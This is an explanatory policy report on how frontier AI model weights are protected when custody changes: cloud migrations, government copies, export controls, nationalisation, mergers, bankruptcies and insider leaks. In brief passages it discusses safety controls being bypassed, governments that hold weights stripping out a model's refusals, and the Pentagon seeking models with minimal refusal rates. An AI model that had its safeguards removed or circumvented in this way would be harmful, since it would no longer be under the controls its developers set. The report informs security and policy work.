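The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, has published a matrix that helps to compare these kinds of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. They rated a risk as high where a type of access is a primary means of attack, medium where it helps substantially, and low where its contribution is indirect or limited. These are some of their ratings:

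| Risk | Sending queries | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals | Access to computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Bypassing safety controls | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
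| Access that outlasts permission | Medium | Not applicable | High | High |

Query access carries a medium risk of theft because someone can train an imitation on the model's answers. This takes many queries, which the developer can limit or notice. Someone who can read the weights may be able to take an exact copy.

A partner with a full copy on its own servers can read the weights, change them and control the infrastructure. The matrix rates these powers in separate columns and has no combined category. Because the partner has all three, it is reasonable to use the highest rating from the three columns, which gives a high risk in every row. A host that stores only encrypted weights is closer to the infrastructure column, provided the encryption and confidential computing work.

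Hurel and colleagues recommend login details that expire automatically. These work well for ending access through an interface, but they don't affect a copy of the weights that a partner already holds. For that copy, the developer has to rely on a contract requiring deletion or on keys that the partner cannot extract.

The ratings are less certain when applied to cloud companies. Hurel and colleagues designed the matrix for outside evaluators of closed models, and they describe the ratings as indicative. For theft through infrastructure, they consider only side-channel attacks. An ordinary cloud administrator may have easier ways to steal weights, so the "medium" rating could be too low. Google supported the project, although the authors say the views are their own.

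### The stages of a cloud migration

AI companies publish little about how they move weights between clouds, but the main stages are fairly predictable from the work involved. Suppose a developer wants to move a model from one provider to another without interrupting service.

When a developer changes cloud providers, engineers copy the weights to the new provider, test the model there and move users across in batches. The old copy keeps running in case the new service fails, so there can be two live copies for weeks. The developer should set an end date for the old service before copying begins, because the people responsible for uptime will want to keep it as a spare.

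Whoever creates storage, opens network connections and installs keys at the new provider needs a temporary administrator account, and contractors often need similar rights for a few days. Apple warns that it is exceptionally difficult to enforce limits on highly privileged access while someone is using it, and that criminals routinely try to steal administrators' login details. People forget to close old accounts because leaving them open inconveniences nobody. Accounts that expire after a day or two are irritating during a migration, but each renewal makes somebody confirm that the access is still necessary.

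When weights move to a new provider, its technicians can physically reach the machines, as can some delivery and repair workers. A running server is harder to protect from them than an encrypted disk, and Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone against attacks from outside the protected program. The developer therefore needs to know who can enter the room and replace parts, as well as who has a login.

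Engineers are especially likely to make extra copies before a risky change. Apple gives the example of an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage and accidentally copies sensitive user data. The same could happen to weights, and scheduled backups might then send them to another site. Encryption doesn't protect a backup that also includes the decryption key. Providers also move running programs between machines for maintenance. Lugani and Narjala report that Google can now do this for one series of confidential machines without exposing their encrypted memory. Such a move should not leak the weights, but a developer's log may not record which physical machine the weights were on.

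**Exit from the old provider.** Once the new service is stable, the developer has to close its old accounts, withdraw keys and have the old copies of the weights erased, including backups and converted files. Hurel and colleagues describe infrastructure access as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. The old provider may have little interest in searching thoroughly for copies because it has lost the customer. The developer has the most influence before the final payment, so the contract should make that payment conditional on completing the exit.

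Some arrangements have no planned end. InfoQ calls Apple's use of Google "an expansion, not a migration", because Apple is keeping its own servers running. If the same model runs in both places, the two-copy stage becomes permanent. OpenAI's use of additional clouds has a similar effect, but Microsoft's licence ends in 2032, so Microsoft and OpenAI have until then to agree on what happens to any copies Microsoft still has.

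## Weights in government hands

Governments mostly use frontier models through an interface, without receiving the weights. But a government can also obtain a copy of the weights, order a company to supply one, or take control of the company.

| Degree of involvement | Who has the weights | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | The developer and perhaps its cloud providers | Yes, routinely |
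| A copy on government machines | The developer and the government | Yes, at Los Alamos in 2025 |
| Compelled delivery | The government gains a copy that the developer did not want to give | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with compulsion in February 2026, but there is no public record of an order for weights |
| Takeover of the company | The government controls the staff, the keys and every copy | No known case at a frontier developer |

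US agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through an interface in August 2026, as Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). The agencies use ChatGPT Enterprise, which is authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. An agency that ends its subscription loses access to the models and has no weights to return.

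Putting a copy of the weights on government machines makes one more party responsible for protecting them. If the government compels an unwilling developer to send the weights, the developer has little reason to do more than the order requires. A government takeover of the developer, like a merger, can change who has custody without moving any files.

### The copy at Los Alamos

In January 2025, Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, Microsoft would also work on the deployment. Venado would move to a classified network and also serve researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories. On 28 August, Los Alamos reported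 that Venado was running o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

The best-known detail of the delivery comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 article by Joshua Keating. Keating writes that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying o3's weights in locked metal briefcases. He names no source for this, and he visited the laboratory eight months later, in January 2026. Neither of the laboratory's announcements mentions briefcases or guards.

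The story is plausible, though, since the SL5 draft also calls for large transfers to go on physical media. Keating does not report whether OpenAI had encrypted the drives or sent the keys separately, which would have mattered more than the lock if someone had stolen a briefcase.

It is also unclear when the weights were first protected by the classified network. Vox reports that Venado moved to that network in August, after a period of general scientific research. The laboratory's August announcement says the move happened "earlier this year" and describes o3 as running there afterwards. If Vox has the order right, the weights spent up to three months on a machine with different users and probably lighter protection.

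According to Vox, the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, an arrangement known as an air gap. The air gap stops a remote intruder from reaching Venado directly or sending the weights out, and it keeps the scientists' questions about nuclear weapons from reaching OpenAI.

The air gap offers less protection against insiders. Staff at all three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, and Livermore is near San Francisco, so the isolated network crosses several states. Most of these people need only a chat window. The greater risk is from the administrators who maintain Venado, since they may be able to copy the weights to a disk and would then only have to get it out of the building. The air gap also doesn't protect OpenAI's own copies of o3, which a thief might find easier to reach.

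Isolation has a cost for the developer as well, since OpenAI cannot watch for misuse or count the copies from outside.

Neither of the laboratory's 2025 announcements explains how OpenAI would update the model, whether it could ask for the weights back, or who would confirm their destruction. Each newer model needs another delivery across the gap, during which someone could bring in altered weights or software. Disposal may also be near, since Vox puts the life of a supercomputer at Los Alamos at three to five years and Venado dates from 2024. The laboratory has to follow strict rules for destroying classified disks, and those rules probably cover the weights. But they exist to protect the government's secrets, and nothing public gives OpenAI a right to witness the destruction.

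### The Defense Production Act threat

OpenAI agreed to its delivery, but the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the meeting, analyses the threat.

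Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not give up the two limits, which it had kept since it first sold to the military. The Pentagon considered the new wording essential. It also had practical complaints, because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

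The deadline passed without any public order under the Act. Instead, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. A federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" in August, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

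On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, by two votes to one, in a parallel case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. Anthropic was considering further review. The dispute began with a threat to compel supply, but so far it has left the Pentagon with less access to Claude than it had before. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that it was hard to reconcile calling a company a security risk with calling its product essential to defence.

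Whether the Act could have worked depends on what the government demanded. Its priorities power lets the government have its orders filled first when it buys something a company already sells. Agencies use this power regularly, and nobody in this dispute contested it. The Act also lets the government compel contracts and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". These powers go much further but are largely untested, and the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

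The government could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same product, with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of its service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

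Forcing Anthropic to train the refusals out of Claude looks much more like ordering a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress should have clearly stated any power to make companies supply what they do not ordinarily supply, but has not. Some federal agencies read the Act more broadly, and the government could also cite the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. A court might have to decide whether training a model is speech. If it is, the order would compel Anthropic to express values it rejects.

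The Pentagon can also use contracts to seek a more compliant model. It asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle revealed in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), after The Intercept sued for the records.

Rozenshtein does not discuss an order to hand over the weights, but his reasoning extends to one. The weights already exist, so Anthropic would not have to make anything. But Anthropic sells customers access to its models and keeps the weights, and a federal regulation lets companies reject priority orders for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government might reply that Anthropic already lets cloud companies run its models. An order for the weights would probably be harder to defend than a change of contract terms and easier to defend than forced retraining. But it could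 have the same result as retraining, because a government with the weights could remove the model's refusals on its own.

Rozenshtein expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest, since refusal can bring criminal penalties, and to ask a court immediately for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. Complying first is reasonable when the government demands a service, which the company can withdraw if it wins. If the government demands weights, the company would need the restraining order before delivering them, because it could not confirm that the government had obeyed a later order to delete them.

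Congress had last extended the Defense Production Act through September 2026. In October the US Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for refineries under Title III, which finances industry (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Hegseth's threat probably rested on Title I, which contains the Act's powers of compulsion, so the refinery money is weak evidence about whether another secretary could repeat the threat.

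### Export controls and early access

The Commerce Department has mostly focused on who else may receive a model. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to model weights, but the government never enforced it. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. The replacement mainly covers chips and data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

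On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, a US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' guardrails and reach their hacking abilities.

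Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted the company's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list of partners "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement altogether, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

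The legal basis was new in two ways. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Companies had also relied on opinions the department published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which they took to mean that using software remotely is not an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes technology-transfer laws being stretched to cover "mere usage". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

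The June letters gave the government control over who could use the models for 18 days, but not custody of the weights. Customers lost access to a model whose files were intact. A similar letter could also interrupt a handover. If it arrived halfway through a migration between cloud providers, when both had copies and some of the engineers were foreign nationals, the developer might need a licence before those engineers could finish the move or delete the old copy.

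Export controls are least useful once a developer has published a model's weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

The government has also arranged to see models before their release. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, a developer may ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model" and then give the government access for up to 30 days. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no response times and gives developers little ability to challenge the answer. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon, which acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), are in charge, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

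Public descriptions of the scheme refer to access, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes the scheme's purpose as a cybersecurity review. Reviewers can test a model's hacking skills through an interface. But the White House decided to keep the detailed framework secret, and it was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed what remained unknown. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that some reviewers receive weights. If the NSA did get a copy, someone would have to make sure it was deleted after 30 days.

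The scheme is voluntary, and De Mooy (2026) concludes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the government has no statutory authority, other than the Defense Production Act, to make companies hand over models. She also thinks the labs cooperated over the summer because resisting would have been worse for them. A company under that kind of pressure might agree to supply weights even though no law required it to.

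### The security case for nationalisation

No government has taken over a frontier developer, so people who argue about nationalisation have to reason from how governments protect other secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that private companies could not keep their weights from China's intelligence services without the government's help. The protections he wanted included isolated data centres as physically secure as military bases, and staff with security clearances working in rooms built to resist eavesdropping.

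Much of this is persuasive. A government can examine an employee's finances and foreign contacts more deeply than an employer usually can. Its counterintelligence officers may learn from their own spying that a foreign service has recruited someone inside a company. Los Alamos also already had a closed network to offer OpenAI, while most companies would have to build one.

A single project would also leave fewer places to rob. At the invented 2% annual risk used earlier, the chance of at least one theft from five independent developers is:

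1 − 0.98⁵ = 1 − 0.904 = 0.096, or 9.6%.

A single project could be almost five times as likely as each company was to lose its weights and still do no worse by this measure. But the measure treats all thefts as equal, and someone who stole the single project's weights might get the combined work of all five companies.

### The case against

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) against a US "Manhattan Project" for AI. They expected rivals to notice it and respond with hostile measures, including sabotage. A rival willing to sabotage a project would presumably also try harder to steal from it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), thought the effect of a single Western project on security was unclear. Their main objection was that it would concentrate too much power.

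Clearances and guarded sites have failed before. The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked on the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Hackers broke into the US Office of Personnel Management, which held the background checks of people with clearances.

The transfer itself would be dangerous. Until the five companies had deleted their copies, the national project would be a sixth custodian, and the annual risk in the example would rise to 11.4%. A government acting in a crisis might also insist on completing the transfer in days, leaving little time to search for stray copies. Secure buildings take years to prepare, so at first the project would probably have to use the companies' existing data centres, with many of the same technicians.

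Government custody would also mean losing staff. Many researchers might fail to get a clearance, refuse to apply for one, or resign over military work. The June export-control letter created a similar problem on a small scale, because it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff and Lutnick had to exempt them two weeks later. Researchers who left would take know-how with them, possibly to another country, and the government would struggle to replace them. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that on AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

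The most serious objection to government custody may be the loss of outside checks. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company had its own lawyers and a reason to sue, and courts examined the evidence in public. A nationalised developer would be unlikely to sue the government that owned it. Officials could also classify the fact that a copy had gone missing, and the Illinois law would not force them to report it because it does not cover governments. Congressional committees and inspectors general could investigate, but only if someone alerted them to a problem.

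The government could provide much of what Aschenbrenner wanted while leaving the weights with the companies. It could vet their staff, warn them about foreign intelligence operations and test their defences. That would avoid a rushed handover and leave an outside party able to object, but attackers would have several targets instead of one. Government custody would improve security most where a company could not or would not pay for the protection its weights need.

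## Acquisitions, mergers and bankruptcies

Several AI companies agreed to be bought in 2026. Their announcements included prices and new job titles but little about the weights, so the best evidence on security in mergers comes from other industries, especially hotels.

### The deals and their models

The clearest case of a frontier model changing owners is SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026. The share deal reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in Illinois's law. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, so custody probably changed less than it would have in a sale to an unrelated buyer.

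The chip designer AMD completed its $8.2 billion purchase of World Labs in November, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). World Labs makes models that generate three-dimensional scenes. Its newest, Atlas, can build a virtual copy of a factory from a few photographs, according to Deutscher's *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (2026). Atlas is a specialised model, not a frontier model in the usual sense, though it may be among the best in its field.

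Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, as Stan reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The deal has not closed, and on 4 December Nvidia was still aiming to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

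Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, and most of the weights on its site are public. But customers also store private models there, and some of those customers compete with Nvidia. If Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face closes, Nvidia will own the company that holds their weights. Nvidia has promised that the platform will stay independent and will not favour Nvidia's chips, but these commercial promises do not specify who can access private models.

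Some deals give a company access to a developer's models without an acquisition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection continued as a company and kept the models. Its best one, Inflection-2.5, was close to the frontier at the time, though newer models have long since overtaken it. Under such a licence both companies may keep a copy indefinitely, with no duty to delete it. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger and cleared it that September after assessing its effect on competition, not security.

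### From due diligence to closing

During due diligence, the buyer's inspection of the company before signing, the buyer can test a model's performance through an interface without receiving the weights. Checking that the seller has the right to sell the model requires more access. *The New Distressed Asset* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, recommends that buyers of a failed company's model reconstruct where its training data came from. The records needed for this contain much of the know-how a competitor would want, and losing bidders may see them too.

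Due diligence can miss serious security problems. Verizon agreed to buy Yahoo's internet business in July 2016. Yahoo disclosed a breach of 500 million accounts that September and another of a billion in December. Verizon then cut the price by $350 million. In October 2017, almost four months after the deal closed, the public learned that the breach disclosed in December had affected all three billion accounts.

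The gap between signing and closing lasted about six weeks for AMD and could last ten months for Nvidia. Until a deal closes, competition law requires the buyer and the target to keep operating separately. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act forbids the buyer in a large deal from taking control before a waiting period ends. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million for breaking this rule.

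A buyer that notices a badly protected server between signing and closing can't take over and fix it. The contract can oblige the seller to maintain its defences and report breaches, but the seller's own staff have to do the work, and some of them may expect to lose their jobs. The rule against taking control before closing has one security benefit, since it gives the seller a good reason to refuse if the buyer asks for the weights early. If the seller refuses and regulators later block the deal, the buyer has no copy to return.

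### Closing day and the months after it

Impersonation is easier on closing day, when the buyer takes control of the seller's accounts and keys, because employees expect instructions and new logins from people they have never met. If the seller was part of a larger group, the group's administrators keep their access until someone revokes it.

The buyer then usually connects the two companies' networks, since working together is often the point of the deal. World Labs' researchers will continue their own model work and also help AMD's engineers design future hardware and software. They can do this without giving the rest of AMD access to the weights, as long as the servers holding the weights stay on a separate network.

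When a buyer acquires only part of a company, the seller often keeps running the computers for some months under a transitional services agreement. The buyer owns the weights during that time, but the seller's administrators can still access them. The seller has little reason to spend money on systems it is about to give up, and it can't delete its copy of the weights because that copy is still in use.

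### What Marriott inherited from Starwood

Marriott bought the Starwood hotel group for about $13 billion in 2016. By then, an intruder had been in Starwood's network for 26 months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | An intruder enters Starwood's network |
| November 2015 | Marriott announces the purchase; four days later Starwood discloses a separate theft of payment-card data |
| September 2016 | The purchase closes |
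| September 2018 | A monitoring tool flags a suspicious query on Starwood's guest database |
| November 2018 | Marriott tells the public |
| October 2020 | The UK Information Commissioner's Office fines Marriott £18.4 million |
| October 2024 | Marriott settles with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and agrees to pay $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia |

The intruder reached 339 million guest records, including 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers. A query that only counted the rows in a table led to the discovery of the intrusion. Someone had run it with an administrator's login, and when investigators asked the administrator about it, they learned that someone else had used the login.

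The British regulator found that Marriott had not monitored its databases and most powerful accounts closely enough, had not hardened critical servers and had encrypted too little of the data. The fine covered only the period after Europe's new data protection law took effect in May 2018. Marriott told the regulator it could do only limited due diligence on Starwood's systems before the purchase. The FTC also alleged weak passwords, outdated software and poor separation between parts of the network. The FTC's settlement requires independent security assessments every two years for 20 years.

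Joining the networks did not cause this breach, since Marriott's own reservations ran on a different network and, by Marriott's account, the intruder stayed on Starwood's. Separation protected Marriott's data but not Starwood's, because the old system kept running for two years with the intruder inside. A buyer that isolates an AI developer's network after a purchase would likewise remain exposed to any intruder already inside until it had searched that network. It might also have less time to search, since an intruder needs to copy the weights only once.

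A buyer can inherit weak defences even if no intruder is present at the time of the sale. UnitedHealth, an insurer, bought the medical payments processor Change Healthcare in October 2022. Sixteen months later, criminals got in through a remote-access portal that did not require multi-factor authentication, and the breach affected about 190 million people. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the company was still modernising Change's technology when the attack happened.

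In *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (2023), Nan Clement of the University of Texas at Dallas studied US records from 2010 to 2022. She found that merging hospitals had about a 6% chance of a breach in the two years around the deal, compared with 3% at other times. This fits the argument that handovers raise risk. But she could count only the breaches that hospitals found and reported, and a merger may prompt people to look harder. Hospitals also differ from AI developers in what they hold and who attacks them, so although the finding is a reason for caution, it can't be used to estimate the risk to model weights.

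### Weights in a bankruptcy

A bankrupt company in the United States usually goes through Chapter 11 or Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code. Under Chapter 11, its managers normally stay in charge while a court supervises them. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over and sells its remaining assets. The trustee, whose job is to raise money for creditors, may know nothing about AI.

A bankruptcy trustee may have to establish whether a company has a model at all before counting the copies. The parent of Builder.ai, which sold AI-assisted app development, entered Chapter 7 in June 2025 amid allegations that human programmers had done much of the work the company attributed to AI. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (February 2026), Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues urge lawyers to bring in technical experts early to establish whether such a company's AI is real and who controls it.

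*Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, says the law protects weights mostly as trade secrets, if at all. That protection depends on the owner taking reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, but failing companies have often cut security staff and spending. These cuts make theft easier and weaken the owner's legal claim against the thief. Showing the weights to bidders without strict confidentiality terms could weaken that claim further.

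As engineers leave, the trustee loses the people who know where the backups are and who has the keys. The hosting bills continue. Builder.ai reportedly owed Amazon $85 million and Microsoft $30 million for cloud services. A bankruptcy filing generally stops creditors from collecting old debts without the court's permission, which gives the estate some protection from an unpaid provider. But the estate has to pay for hosting after the filing, and once the cash runs out the provider has little reason to keep storing the files. Copying the weights to cheap disks would prevent their loss, but somebody would have to guard the disks.

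The law firm Spencer Fane encourages trustees to look for value in a company's internal chat archives, code repositories and emails, which AI developers will buy as training data. It warns that these may include privileged legal advice and other companies' trade secrets. A failed AI developer's records would probably also include its own methods and perhaps some passwords, so a trustee could guard the weights carefully and still sell much of the know-how behind them separately.

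Licensed copies of the weights raise further problems in a bankruptcy. If the developer goes bankrupt, a customer with a licence to its weights can often keep the licence by continuing to pay royalties, even if the developer is sold. If the customer goes bankrupt, it generally can't transfer a non-exclusive licence without the developer's consent, so a buyer might get servers that still hold the weights but no right to use them. The developer should insist that the weights be deleted before any hardware is sold or returned to a leasing company.

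Baker Donelson also recommends escrow, in which a third party stores the weights and releases them to a customer if the developer becomes insolvent. That protects customers against a sudden loss of service but adds another custodian.

### Character.AI's auction

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. It filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

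Public descriptions of the Character.AI sale documents mention models but not weights. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists "AI models" among the assets won by Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, along with the brand, the website and the apps. The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The announcement does not say which files the buyer will get or whether Character.AI will delete its own copies. The 48-page contract template left the list of assets blank and offered everything "as is", as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The final contract may be more specific.

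The buyer may not be the only company with the technology. Disney is paying $20 million for certain legal claims and a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Disney signed a transition services agreement with Character.AI on 18 September, more than three weeks before the filing, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Google hired Character.AI's founders in August 2024 and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's language models, so it may still have copies of older models.

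None of these is a frontier model today. After the founders left, Character.AI largely stopped training large models from scratch and adapted open ones instead, so a stolen copy would do limited harm.

The public dispute was about users' data. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data, and the template included none of them. The sale terms now exclude the accounts of users under 18. Bankruptcy law lets a court appoint a privacy ombudsman when a company wants to sell personal information contrary to its privacy policy. It provides no equivalent for the sale of a dangerous model, so if a frontier developer failed, a government agency or a creditor would itself have to raise the risk.

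The court also learned late who was behind the opening bid. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, and the next day Character.AI named it as the opening bidder while trying to keep its backer secret. The judge approved the bid on condition that the company reveal the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The seller of a frontier model would need to know who was backing a bidder before letting it inspect anything.

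The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close around the end of the month, only 80 days after it filed. A second company, Immersive Holdings, is ready to buy the platform if the first deal fails. This backup offer protects the creditors, but it may also give a losing bidder a reason to keep its confidential documents until closing.

### Foreign buyers

The US government can stop some sales through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury. CFIUS reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business, including purchases out of bankruptcy, and some smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology or data. The full process can take 105 days, with 45 for a review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for a presidential decision. That is longer than Character.AI's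 entire planned bankruptcy, though a 30-day procedure exists for simpler cases.

CFIUS can approve a deal with conditions. For an AI developer, it might require that only US citizens administer the servers, that the weights stay in the country and that an outside monitor check the logs. If no conditions would adequately address the security risk, the president can block the purchase or order the buyer to sell what it acquired.

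An order to sell comes too late if the buyer has already copied the files. The Chinese company Kunlun bought a majority of the dating app Grindr in 2016 without seeking CFIUS approval. CFIUS later pressed Kunlun to sell, which it did in 2020. By then, according to Reuters, Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to users' personal data for several months.

In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell its US business, destroy every copy of the American users' data and certify that it had done so. The order also allowed CFIUS to audit the result. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and no sale took place under it. Similar wording could cover model weights, although an auditor would struggle to prove that no copy remained abroad.

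CFIUS can also review a deal only if it involves an investment. If a foreign company only took a licence and hired some engineers, as Microsoft did with Inflection, the deal might fall outside CFIUS's authority. The government would then have to rely on export controls, but it has withdrawn the only general rule that applied them to weights.

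## Insider theft and leaks around handovers

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. But two sets of restricted weights had become public by then, apparently because legitimate recipients passed on their copies. Court records also include cases in which employees changing jobs copied secret AI documents and code, but not weights.

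On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid it there about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Constantin reported in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026) that a court filing showed he had a one-way ticket out of the country. He pleaded not guilty, the news site Ifeng reported in November.

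OpenAI had "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or removed weights, as Tucker reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), but that does not rule it out. Meetings in the room often covered the company's commercial relationships, so a recording could also have revealed the date of a planned transfer.

The Bengio finding covers only thefts that somebody noticed, confirmed and made public. A developer may not know that someone has stolen a copy, and one that does know has commercial reasons not to disclose the theft.

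### Copies that recipients leaked

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests for some copies, but the weights had already spread.

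Someone with approved access almost certainly leaked Meta's model weights, though the company never publicly named anyone. Confirming a researcher's identity through an application form does not control what they do with the files. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If 1,000 people each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking their copy (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

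The second leak came from a single customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, soon confirmed it was an old Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

The leaked Mistral files were compressed versions that used fewer bits per parameter. At five bits each, 70 billion parameters take up about 44 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Mensch said the model carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy, but he did not say whether it had led Mistral to the customer.

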